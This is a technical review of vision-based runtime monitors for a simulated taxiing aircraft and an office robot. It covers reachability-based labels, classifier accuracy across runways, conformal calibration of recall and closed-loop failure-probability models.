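
The failure that took 145 runs to find involves a strip of paint at the side of the KMWH runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal plotted the morning tube for aircraft 110 m along the runway, the unsafe region was unusually large on the right-hand side. They simulated a run starting inside that region and looked at the images. TaxiNet had mistaken the strip for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway.

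They tested this explanation by covering the strip in the image with a patch the colour of the runway. The aircraft then taxied safely from the same starting state. At 9 pm it also taxied safely with no patch, because the strip was too dark to see. Finally, they took night-time images from that state and blended in the morning version of the strip at different strengths. TaxiNet's error in estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline shrank as the strip got dimmer. Since only the strip changed, this is good evidence that it caused the failure.

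Although darkness sometimes helps, the night tube was larger than the morning tube near the left edge at 190 m along the runway. TaxiNet couldn't see the centreline properly from there at night, and an aircraft that taxied safely in the morning left the runway at night.

The tubes also contained more unsafe states to the right of the centreline than to the left. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute this to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by moving the camera.

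Other changes in the scene made little difference. Chakraborty and colleagues found similar tubes for morning and evening, although the aircraft casts a visible shadow on the runway in the evening. Clear and overcast skies also gave similar tubes. TaxiNet's preprocessing averages away most of the visible colour difference between these images before the network receives them.

### Separating bad vision from limited steering

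Chakraborty and Bansal compared TaxiNet's tube with the tube for their hypothetical perfect network to separate failures caused by vision from the rest. States in the perfect network's tube lead to failure even without vision errors, so the states found only in TaxiNet's tube lead to failure because of its errors. Most of these lie near the left and right edges of the runway.

Both tubes use the same steering law, so the comparison doesn't show that the remaining failures were unavoidable. In the earlier example, an aircraft 9.5 m out and pointing 12 degrees outward reached 10.08 m with perfect vision. Doubling the steering law's weight on heading would keep the same aircraft on the runway, with a peak of about 9.95 m, so the steering law caused that failure.

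A third tube would isolate the hopeless cases. Its Hamiltonian would use the best turn available to the aircraft in place of the controller's command:

$$H(x,t) = \max_{u}\, \nabla V(x,t) \cdot f(x,u).$$

States in that tube fail whatever the steering does, so a fallback controller that only steers couldn't save them either.

### The robot in the office

The wheeled robot's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. A network takes a colour image, the robot's speeds and its goal location, and outputs a point to drive towards. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path to that point. The images come from a dataset of building interiors. The state grid has 51 points on each position axis and 21 on each of the other three axes, about 24 million points in all.

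Because the robot has to reach a goal, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which it gets within 0.3 m of the goal without hitting anything. They treated every state outside the tube as unsafe, including any from which the robot would hit nothing but never reach the goal.

The robot clipped furniture, as described earlier, but the tube also led to failures with less obvious causes:

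- It tried to drive through gaps between chairs and tables that were too narrow for its 20 cm radius. The gaps looked passable in the image. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest that a depth sensor might help.
- In one recess, it only had to continue straight ahead but turned into the wall on its right. When they recoloured that wall to match another one, the network chose a point on the floor instead.
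- It drove into a glass door with a low wooden frame, apparently because the floor was visible through the glass.

They didn't compute a perfect-vision tube for the robot because they reasoned that a fully controllable robot with perfect vision could avoid a collision from any free position. But the robot's acceleration is limited, so it can't stop in time if it is already rolling towards a wall a few centimetres away. Some failures very close to obstacles may therefore have nothing to do with vision.

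### Where the labels go wrong

A tube is a calculation with errors of its own, and the labels inherit them.

A grid method uses the steering command only at the grid points and estimates the slopes of $V$ from neighbouring values. If a marking comes into view between two points, the computed boundary of the tube can be in the wrong place. A finer grid reduces the error, but Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

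Another problem is that labels near the end of the grid depend partly on extrapolation. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s covers up to 40 m in 8 seconds, so from the last 40 m of the 150 m stretch it can run past the area where the researchers rendered images. With a 10-second horizon, the affected stretch is 50 m, a third of the runway studied.

The taxiing equations leave out wind, tyre slip and changes in speed, but the standard theory can handle such disturbances. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of the Hamiltonian, which uses the controller's best command against the worst disturbance that could follow it. For a fixed vision-based controller, the command is already determined, so only the worst disturbance would need to be found.

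In the hand-worked example, a crosswind that adds as much as 0.5 m/s of sideways drift would move the start of the 2-second tube from 5 m to 4 m, and the label of every image taken between those distances would change from safe to unsafe. Adding wind to the analysis would require no new images, because wind changes the aircraft's motion and not what the camera sees from a given state.

Simulated images are harder to correct for. TaxiNet may steer differently on a photograph than on X-Plane's version of the same view, and then even a perfectly calculated tube would be wrong for the real aircraft. In the experiment with the painted strip, TaxiNet's error varied with the strip's brightness, so if X-Plane draws the strip brighter or duller than it really is, the labels around it could be wrong in either direction. TaxiNet learned from X-Plane images, so it probably steers better in the simulator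 than on a real runway, and the real tube is probably larger.

Chakraborty and colleagues list access to a high-fidelity simulator as a key assumption. They say real measurements could replace simulated ones, but collecting them would mean using costly hardware in safety-critical situations. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because the method needs only a photograph from each state, which someone could take by towing a camera around a closed runway. Taking a million photographs for each kind of lighting would still be an enormous amount of work.

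### Checking a learned tube

A neural tube has an additional source of error, because training never brings the loss to exactly zero. Chakraborty and colleagues report that they made the same observations with neural tubes as with the earlier grid tubes, but they don't say how many states the two methods label differently.

Givens and colleagues measured DeepReach's approximation errors on collision avoidance between two aircraft, a problem small enough for a grid solver to give the right answer. DeepReach classified 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe when the aircraft were described by three numbers, and 1.2% when the same problem was described by six. Errors this rare would hardly matter for training a monitor, but the taxiing tubes may well be less accurate, because TaxiNet's command can change abruptly when a marking comes into view, and abrupt changes are harder for a network to fit.

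DeepReach penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the value equally, but overestimates are worse for safety because they can cause a dangerous state to be labeled safe. ConDR trains the network to satisfy the equation with a margin $\epsilon$ on the unsafe side. With this one-sided loss alone, the network labeled every state unsafe, so ConDR adds a second loss term to prevent that. The share of unsafe states labeled safe fell to 0.09% on the problem with three state variables and 0.06% on the one with six. On the six-variable problem, the share of safe states labeled unsafe rose slightly, from 0.3% to 0.65%.

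The margin also gives some protection against errors in the vehicle model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the speed error roughly matched $\epsilon$, so a margin of 0.05 tolerated an error of about 5%. A larger margin made the tube less accurate.

The theorem behind ConDR shows that the exact solution of the shifted equation contains every unsafe state, but a trained network only approximates that solution and may be wrong in places. Givens and colleagues checked the network at 200,000 random points, using a statistical bound that Lin and Bansal (2023) had applied to simulated runs in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The bound holds for 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence, but errors could be much larger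 in the remaining 1%.

Solanki and colleagues go further and prove an error bound that holds everywhere. They use a solver that either finds a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set amount or proves that no such point exists. If it finds one, they retrain the network near that point and run the solver again. Their example was a point mass moving along a line, with a network of 16 neurons. The smallest error bound they could certify was 0.243, which is large for a function whose value at the centre of the starting set is −0.5. The last successful proof took an hour and a half. The taxiing network has about a hundred times as many neurons. The proof also requires a formula for the vehicle's motion, and no formula exists when the motion depends on a rendered image.

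Other recent work tries to improve training. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that a learned function misclassifies and train it further on those. This enlarged the regions they could certify on every benchmark they tried. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes training from the equation alone as still challenging, and covers newer versions of DeepReach that also learn from short simulated plans. These additions don't necessarily make a tube safer. In tests by Givens and colleagues, one of these versions misclassified 2.7% of unsafe states as safe on the three-number problem, over ten times as many as DeepReach.

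For the taxiing aircraft, researchers could check the labels faster by simulating the full run in X-Plane from 1,000 random states and comparing the outcomes with the labels. At 6 seconds a run, this would take 100 minutes. If all 1,000 labels matched, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of labels in the sampled region were wrong, at least for the simulated aircraft. None of the three Southern California papers reports such a check.

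## Training a classifier to recognise unsafe images

The aircraft can't rely on looking up its state in the tube while it taxis, because it would have to use TaxiNet's estimates of that state. In the earlier example with the painted strip, a lookup at the mistaken −3 m would probably return "safe" just as the aircraft starts steering towards the edge. There is also no tube for a runway that nobody has analysed.

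Gupta and colleagues therefore use the tubes only to label training images. They assume that unsafe images share features that a network can learn on a few runways and recognise on others.

### 240,000 labelled images

The 12 tubes cover three runways at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. For each tube, Gupta and colleagues drew 20,000 random states, rendered the images in X-Plane and labelled them.

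The classifier is EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network that had already been trained on other pictures. Gupta and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs the probability that an image is unsafe, and trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data), which took about an hour on one graphics card. If $p$ is that probability and $y$ is the label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, training reduces the cross-entropy loss

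$$-\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

The loss for an unsafe image is 0.11 if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and 2.30 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1. For a safe image, the two losses are swapped. The loss therefore penalises missed failures and false alarms equally, although Gupta and colleagues want a monitor that errs on the side of caution. Any extra caution has to come from the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag.

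The monitor receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas TaxiNet receives 128 grey values, so the monitor can use details that TaxiNet's preprocessing discards. Some later evidence supports giving a monitor its own view of the scene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs of safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous commands. The filter with a separate image encoder trained for safety refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

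### Scores on new runways and in the evening

Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor at 5 pm, a time missing from the training data, on the three training runways and two new ones. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with a newly trained monitor. The table gives percentages for clear and overcast skies. The 2024 figures use the ordinary threshold of 0.5, before calibration, and the 2023 means are simple averages of that paper's figures.

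| Runway | Recall, 2023 | Recall, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMWH (Grant County) | 91.5 / 92.2 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 95.9 / 97.0 | 95.3 / 96.9 |
| KATL (Atlanta) | 97.4 / 95.9 | 99.4 / 99.2 | 98.2 / 98.0 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| PAEI (Eielson, Alaska) | 93.2 / 93.7 | 98.1 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 98.0 | 99.1 / 99.0 |
| KEWR (Newark), new | 96.3 / 94.2 | 95.3 / 96.7 | 96.3 / 96.7 | 94.9 / 95.0 |
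| KSFO (San Francisco), new | 90.3 / 90.6 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 84.8 / 82.1 |
| Mean | 93.5 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 94.3 |

A classifier can have high accuracy without reliably telling safe images from unsafe ones. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot heated a pan of wax, and a simple classifier used colour images to judge whether the wax had overheated. Its accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, was only 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Colour images reveal little about temperature, and the overall accuracy was high because most of the images were safe.

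The taxiing monitor passes this check. Gupta and colleagues report that the tube fills 25.75% of the states in one of their KMWH test cases. If that share holds for the clear-sky test, 91.5% recall and 95.9% accuracy imply false alarms on about 2.6% of safe images and a balanced accuracy of about 94%. The 2023 monitor was not especially cautious, since it missed 8.5% of unsafe images, more than three times its estimated false alarm rate.

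The evening test is easier than it sounds. The shadows and colours are new to the monitor, but TaxiNet's morning and evening tubes are much alike, so the correct labels hardly change. The new runways are a harder test, and the results are mixed. The scores at Newark are close to those on the training runways. At San Francisco, the 2024 monitor caught nearly every unsafe image, but at least 14% of all images were false alarms.

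Between the two studies, average recall rose by 4.5 points and average accuracy fell by 1.5, with almost all of the fall at San Francisco. Several things had changed at once. The 2024 study took its labels from neural tubes instead of grids, used a horizon of 10 seconds instead of 8, and trained for 30 epochs. It also covered a wider range of states, which matters more than it seems to. At KMWH, the range went from 11 m either side of the centreline to 15 m.

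### Aircraft that have already left the runway

With a range of 11 m, about 9% of random states at KMWH are already past the 10 m failure line, and the tube includes them because an aircraft that has failed counts as unsafe. They make up about 35% of the unsafe states. A monitor that flagged only these images would have 35% recall and 83% accuracy, but it would warn only after the aircraft had failed.

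With a range of 15 m, the aircraft is off the runway in a third of all states. If the monitor's images came from this whole range, and a fifth of the states still on the runway were unsafe (slightly more than in 2023), about 71% of the unsafe images would show an aircraft that had already left the runway.

The change in the mixture of unsafe images could explain much of the rise in recall. If the 2023 monitor caught every image from beyond the line, it must have caught about 88% of the unsafe images from the runway itself to reach its overall recall of 92.2% under overcast skies. The same monitor would reach 96.6% on the 2024 mixture, and the 2024 paper reports 96.5%. Under clear skies the same calculation gives 96.3%, against a reported 98.8%, so some real improvement is possible there. Neither paper gives enough information to check the assumptions behind this calculation, but recall for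 on-runway images alone would show whether the monitor improved.

### Edges, markings and lights

Both papers show six images to illustrate what the monitor has learned. Two are views from near the edge of the runway, and two contain side markings that TaxiNet confuses with the centreline. The monitor flags all four. The last two show the same view by day and by night. The monitor flags only the daytime image, which the papers attribute to runway lights helping TaxiNet find its position after dark. They call what the monitor learned an "emergent understanding" of failures that the researchers previously had to find by hand.

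The images show that the monitor gave the right answer in those six cases, but not why. A side marking is near the side of the runway, so an aircraft heading for one is often heading for the edge too, and the monitor may have reacted to the edge. Half of the training images were taken at night, so the monitor could have learned that certain positions are safer in dark images without using the lights. Something other than the lights may also explain why TaxiNet sometimes does better at night, since Chakraborty and Bansal had traced one such case to the unlit strip. Neither later paper describes a test with the runway lights switched off.

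A monitor can have high recall without recognising misleading markings. Random simulation found the strip failure about once in 145 runs, so it accounts for roughly 0.7% of random states, while 25.75% of random states are unsafe. A monitor that missed every strip failure but caught every other unsafe state would still have 97% recall. The monitor would also have had few examples of the strip failure to learn from, about 140 among the 20,000 images for each morning condition at KMWH.

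### Testing for more than the edge

A monitor that only recognised when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outward would still be useful, since that is where TaxiNet fails most. But a conventional line detector might do the same job and would be much easier to verify. The case for a large learned classifier therefore depends on how much more it can do than a line detector.

One way to measure how well distance and heading alone predict which images are unsafe is to train a very simple classifier on their true values, without the image, and test it on the same states as the monitor. If the classifier's recall matches the monitor's at the same false alarm rate, the monitor's score is no evidence that it has learned anything about markings or light.

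A sharper test would use pairs of images from the same state with opposite labels. The tubes already provide such pairs, because some states 110 m along the KMWH runway are unsafe in the morning and safe at 9 pm. A monitor that used only the aircraft's position and heading would give both images in a pair the same answer, so it would be right on exactly half of the images. The further the real monitor's accuracy is above 50%, the more it must be using something else in the scene.

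Researchers can find out what the monitor is responding to by altering the image. For example, they could give it the image in which Chakraborty and Bansal patched over the strip. If the monitor no longer flags the image, it was responding to the strip. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper reports trying this.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, ran a similar test for a simulated car. They slid a black or white square across the camera image and recorded how much the filter's safety estimate changed at each position. With an obstacle directly ahead, only two of the image networks they tried produced filters that responded to it properly. They also found that a network that classified failures well didn't necessarily make a good safety filter, so a monitor that passed all these tests would still need a trial with the vehicle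 moving.

### Random states and ordinary taxiing

Drawing states evenly across the runway gives the classifier many failures to learn from. Ordinary taxiing would provide almost none, because the aircraft usually stays close to the centreline. However, the classifier's score on evenly drawn states is a poor measure of how well it would perform during ordinary taxiing.

The KMWH figures from 2023 are 91.5% recall and false alarms on 2.6% of safe images. On the random states, where about a quarter are unsafe, more than 90% of flags are correct. If only one image in 1,000 were unsafe in real operation, the monitor would correctly flag about 92 images out of 100,000 and raise about 2,600 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

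The real false alarm rate may well be lower, because the monitor's mistakes cluster near the boundary of the tube and an aircraft under good control seldom goes there. The published scores can't confirm this, because only about 325 of the 20,000 random states at KMWH are within 1 m of the centreline and 5 degrees of straight ahead. Even if the monitor made no mistakes on 325 such images, its false alarm rate there could be as high as 0.9%. At 25 images a second, the speed that Gupta and colleagues report for the full system, that would mean about 14 false alarms a minute.

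The obvious remedy is to keep the evenly drawn states for training and add a second test set recorded during normal runs. Chakraborty and colleagues note that their method works with any way of drawing states. Some newer monitors also take their training images from operation. For example, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a visual detector on successful and failed robot runs. This makes the training data more like the images the monitor will receive in use, but it requires letting the robot fail during data collection.

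### Adding earlier frames

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the monitor could use several recent images instead of one. The benefit would be limited in their simulation because, with constant speed and no wind, the aircraft's state and the conditions fully determine what happens next. Earlier images would mainly help the monitor distinguish between states that look almost identical. When a safe and an unsafe state look the same, the monitor has to flag both or neither, and a monitor tuned to catch failures will flag both.

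Outside that simulation, a single image omits important information. Tabbara and colleagues point out that it can't reveal velocity, and they give their networks speed readings or suggest combining several frames. The taxiing monitor has this problem as soon as a fallback controller slows the aircraft, because its labels assume 5 m/s and an image taken at 2 m/s looks the same. A steady crosswind drift of 0.5 m/s is also invisible in one frame, but after two seconds it puts the aircraft a metre from where its heading would have taken it.

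In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates safety-relevant quantities, such as distances, from a sliding window of past images. It checks whether the vehicle has stayed within its limits over the last few steps. The taxiing monitor has to predict the next 8 or 10 seconds, so the sliding-window design would need changes before it could replace the single-frame classifier.

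Extra frames don't help a classifier if none of them shows the relevant information. Kim and colleagues had a robot tip an opaque bottle full of rice. Their camera-only model recognised a spill once the rice was on the plate, but it had rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. Adding a touch sensor to the robot's finger largely solved the problem.

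## What a guarantee on recall does and does not promise

Engineers must choose the unsafe probability at which the monitor raises a flag. The usual threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. Chakraborty and colleagues instead used conformal prediction to set the threshold for a target recall of 99.5%. This method uses held-out examples to bound the error rate on new examples of the same kind.

### From held-out images to a threshold

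Ordinary conformal prediction bounds the error rate over safe and unsafe images together. When failures are rare, that rate can be low even if the monitor misses all of them. The class-conditional version therefore calibrates on unsafe images alone:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe images that played no part in training.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record the score $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives of the image being unsafe. A high score means that the classifier took an unsafe image for a safe one.
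3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a target recall of $1-\alpha$, pick score number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat q$.
4. At run time, flag every image with $p \ge 1 - \hat q$.

With 999 unsafe images and a target of 99.5%, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.995 = 995, so the threshold is the 995th smallest score. The monitor would miss the four images with higher scores.

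If a new unsafe image is drawn from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The monitor flags the image if its score is among the lowest 995, which has a probability of 99.5%. This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no assumptions about how the network works.

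A 99.5% target requires at least 199 unsafe images. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the monitor has to flag everything.

The 99.5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A threshold calculated from 999 images can be slightly too lax by chance, and about one set in 20 would give a true recall below 99.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 calibration images, so chance matters much less there.

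### Why the monitor flags images at 1.9%

Chakraborty and colleagues arrived at $\hat q = 0.981$. This is an upper limit on the score $1 - p$, so the monitor raises a flag whenever $p$ is at least 0.019. An image that the classifier rates 97% likely to be safe ($p = 0.03$) therefore still triggers the fallback.

On the calibration data, a threshold of 0.5 would have given a recall of 98.25%. Lowering it to 0.019 raised recall to 99.5%. The classifier assigns the remaining 0.5% of unsafe images a probability of more than 98.1% of being safe.

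The proof that the method bounds recall is short. The condition $p \ge 1-\hat q$ is the same as $s \le \hat q$, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{P(\text{flag and unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{unsafe}) = P(s \le \hat q \mid \text{unsafe}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The last step is the ranking argument above. In conformal prediction, the probability that the method's answer includes the true label is usually called coverage. For the unsafe class, coverage is the same as recall.

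The proof of the recall guarantee doesn't involve safe images, and it holds for any classifier, even a useless one. After calibration, a classifier that output random numbers would flag about 99.5% of both unsafe and safe images. A better classifier gives the same guarantee with fewer false alarms.

### Calibrated results on five runways

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the evening test with two thresholds other than 0.5. They set one using calibration images taken in the training conditions, and the other by recalibrating with labelled images from the test conditions.

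Mean recall rose from 98.0% without calibration to 99.2% with calibration on training conditions and to 99.5% with recalibration. Mean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8% and then to 87.3%. The table gives the percentages for each runway under clear and overcast skies.

| Runway | Recall, training conditions | Recall, recalibrated | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
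| KMWH | 99.5 / 98.3 | 99.7 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 94.8 | 87.3 / 93.5 |
| KATL | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 94.3 / 97.9 | 92.4 / 97.2 |
| PAEI | 99.2 / 98.7 | 99.5 / 99.1 | 98.8 / 98.9 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
| KEWR, new | 98.1 / 98.8 | 98.7 / 99.3 | 89.0 / 91.1 | 84.8 / 88.6 |
| KSFO, new | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 72.3 / 70.1 | 67.0 / 64.8 |

The paper describes the calibrated recall as 99.5% or higher for the training environments, but its table shows this for only three of the six cases on the training runways. Recall falls short at KMWH under overcast skies and at PAEI under both clear and overcast skies. The largest shortfall is at Newark (KEWR) under clear skies, where the monitor missed 1.9% of unsafe images, almost four times the 0.5% limit.

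These shortfalls don't contradict the guarantee, which didn't apply to these tests because the calibration set contained no evening images and none from the two new runways. Chakraborty and colleagues say one shouldn't expect it to hold exactly in those cases.

Recalibration brought mean recall up to the target but left four of the ten cases below it. A guarantee on average recall allows this. If nine tenths of the unsafe images come from places where recall is 99.9%, recall on the remaining tenth can be as low as 95.9% and overall recall will still be 99.5%.

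Recalibration also requires knowing which of the new images are unsafe, and to find out, somebody has to compute a reachable tube for the new runway. An aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airport couldn't do this while taxiing, even though the paper calls the procedure "online".

### The price in false alarms

At San Francisco (KSFO) under clear skies, accuracy fell from 84.8% without calibration to 67.0% after recalibration. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $R$ the recall and $w$ the share of images that are unsafe. The false alarm rate is then

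$$F = 1 - \frac{A - wR}{1-w}.$$

The paper doesn't give $w$ for this test, so the table uses both a quarter, which is close to the share in one KMWH case, and a half, in case many of the images show aircraft already off the runway.

| KSFO, clear skies | No calibration | Training conditions | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| False alarm rate if 25% of images are unsafe | 20% | 37% | 44% |
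| False alarm rate if 50% of images are unsafe | 30% | 55% | 66% |

The recalibrated monitor classifies 99.9% of unsafe images correctly but only 67.0% of all images. Its accuracy on safe images must therefore be below 67.0%, so it raises false alarms on more than 33% of them, whatever share of all images is unsafe.

Recalibration barely helped in San Francisco, where recall was already above 99%. If a quarter of the images are unsafe, then for every 1,000 images it catches about one more unsafe image and adds about 180 false alarms.

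The pattern suggests that all five runways shared one threshold. Newark required a stricter threshold than San Francisco, so sharing one made San Francisco's result worse. A separate threshold for each runway would have kept San Francisco close to 0.5 and given each runway its own guarantee. That would require at least 199 unsafe images from every runway, which is few compared with the 40,000 images in the calibration set.

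The increase in false alarms varies a lot between runways. At PAEI under clear skies, again assuming that a quarter of the images are unsafe, false alarms rise only from 0.6% to 1.8%. The classifier separates safe from unsafe images well there, so a lower threshold flags few safe ones.

### Images, runs and accidents

It is easy to read "99.5% recall" as "the aircraft will be safe 99.5% of the time". There are three different claims here:

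- Recall: the monitor flags at least 99.5% of unsafe images drawn at random.
- Detection in time: when the aircraft is heading for failure, the monitor raises a flag while the fallback can still prevent it.
- Safety: the aircraft stays on the runway.

Calibrating on individual images supports only the claim about recall. Suppose 1,000 runs would each end in failure after 8 seconds. At 25 images a second, each run produces 200 unsafe images, for a total of 200,000. A monitor with 99.5% recall misses 1,000 of them. If it misses one image in each run, it still flags the other 199, and the missed images probably do no harm. But suppose the fallback can save the aircraft only if the monitor flags an image in the first second. With the same recall, the monitor could miss the first 25 images in each of 40 runs, and it would then be too late in 4% of the runs.

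How the misses cluster determines which of these is closer to the truth. At 5 m/s the aircraft moves only 20 cm between images, so successive images are nearly the same, and a classifier that misses one will probably miss the next.

This clustering also invalidates the ranking argument, which assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent random draws from one set of conditions meet this assumption, but successive frames from a moving camera don't, because shuffling them would produce a sequence that no aircraft could have recorded. The fallback complicates this further, since slowing or steering the aircraft changes which images come next.

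Detecting a failure before it happens doesn't ensure safety either, because the fallback still has to prevent it. A monitor could flag every failing run, but some alarms might come when the aircraft is already too close to the edge to stop or turn.

### One score for each run

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, take only one frame from each calibration run because frames within a run depend on one another. Separate runs are independent, so their scores are exchangeable.

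Their monitor looks for perception faults, which they define as estimates that are wrong by more than 1.3 m in distance or 7 degrees in heading. Its warning signal comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from clear-sky morning images, so a large rebuilding error suggests that a new image is unfamiliar.

In each calibration run, engineers record the warning signal at the moment the first fault occurs. Suppose 99 runs contain a fault and the engineers accept a 5% risk of missing one. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the signal exceeds the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded values. A new run's signal at its first fault is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to these values, and the monitor misses the fault only if the signal falls in one of the lowest five.

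The monitor also checks every earlier frame, but this can't increase the risk of a miss, because an extra check can only make the alarm sound earlier.

The general bound has three terms. If $\delta$ is the accepted risk and $m$ is the number of calibration runs with a fault, then

$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault} \mid \text{a fault occurs}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + \text{TV}.$$

TV is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. In the example with 99 runs, the bound is 6% if nothing has changed since calibration and 16% if the distance is 0.1. Sinha and colleagues note that this distance cannot be bounded tightly without further assumptions.

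The test of the method used a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In one demonstration, rain started after 20 seconds, and without protection the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs with varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk level they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even at a 5% bound. At a 10% bound, the aircraft never exceeded its limits.

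This result goes further than a guarantee on recall because it covers whole runs and includes the fallback, which brakes the aircraft to a stop. The safety proof depends on a controller that always keeps a safe stop available and on the fallback staying in control after an alarm, since the method doesn't let the aircraft return to normal operation.

An alarm counts as false only if the run contains no perception fault, so the near-zero false alarm rate does not include unnecessary stops in runs that had a fault. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, though most or all of these followed a real perception error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tuning monitors to detect only the faults that lead to failures.

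The tests also drew their weather from the same mix as the calibration runs. The vision network had not been trained on rain or snow, but the calibration runs included both. The experiment therefore confirms the bound when the total variation distance is zero, but does not show how the monitor would perform in weather missing from the 100 calibration runs.

The same idea could give the closed-loop taxiing monitor a guarantee of timely detection. Researchers could simulate TaxiNet from random states until they had 199 runs that left the runway but that the fallback could have saved. For each run, they would record the highest unsafe probability that the monitor gave up to the last moment when the fallback could still have worked. The lowest of the 199 recorded values would become the threshold. The monitor would then flag a new run of the same kind in time with a probability of at least 99.5%.

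If a fifth of the starting states on the runway lead to failure, this would take about 1,000 runs, or 100 minutes of computing, plus extra runs to replace those in which failure was unavoidable from the start. The fallback would have to keep control after the first flag, which it does not do in the present design. The threshold might turn out so low that the monitor flagged almost everything, which would still be useful to know.

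### From error rates to the probability of leaving the taxiway

Another approach is to assume that the network will make errors and calculate how often they add up to a failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* for a version of TaxiNet that Boeing was developing. They defined failure as the aircraft being more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

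They divide the distance into five bands and the heading into three (left, straight and right). They then count how many of 11,108 labelled images the network puts in the wrong band. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of these images. The network classified 4,748 of them as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right", which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole system. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves to a new band. This makes the model a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability of a failure within a given number of steps.

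The model can also include a monitor, which the paper calls a run-time guard. The guard checks neuron values inside TaxiNet against rules that identify images likely to produce an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it hands control to a pilot or another fail-safe.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. The network put the heading in the right band for 76% of the images the guard accepted, compared with 70% of all images. By these counts, the network was right about the heading in only 42% of the rejected images. The guard was therefore rejecting harder images, but it also discarded 840 for which the network had the right heading band.

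Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. They show the probabilities only as curves, but the extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the model, so we can work out the first two steps by hand.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Without the guard, the controller has a 26.6% chance of turning it right for no reason. Once the aircraft is pointing right, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning it further right, past the 35-degree limit, mostly because the network mistakes the heading for left. Multiplying the two chances gives a failure probability of about 1.0% after two steering decisions. With the guard, the chances fall to 23.7% and 1.8%, and the failure probability falls to about 0.4%.

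A fairly modest improvement in accuracy more than halves this failure probability, because the failure requires two mistakes in a row and the guard makes both less likely. Recall alone doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how errors combine as the aircraft moves.

However, the model treats the errors at successive steps as independent, so it puts the probability of ten rejected pictures in a row at $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million for each steering decision. The paper takes this low probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But the ten pictures come from almost the same place, in the same light and weather. If fog caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the other nine. In the extreme case where the conditions fully determine the result, the probability of aborting is 17.9%.

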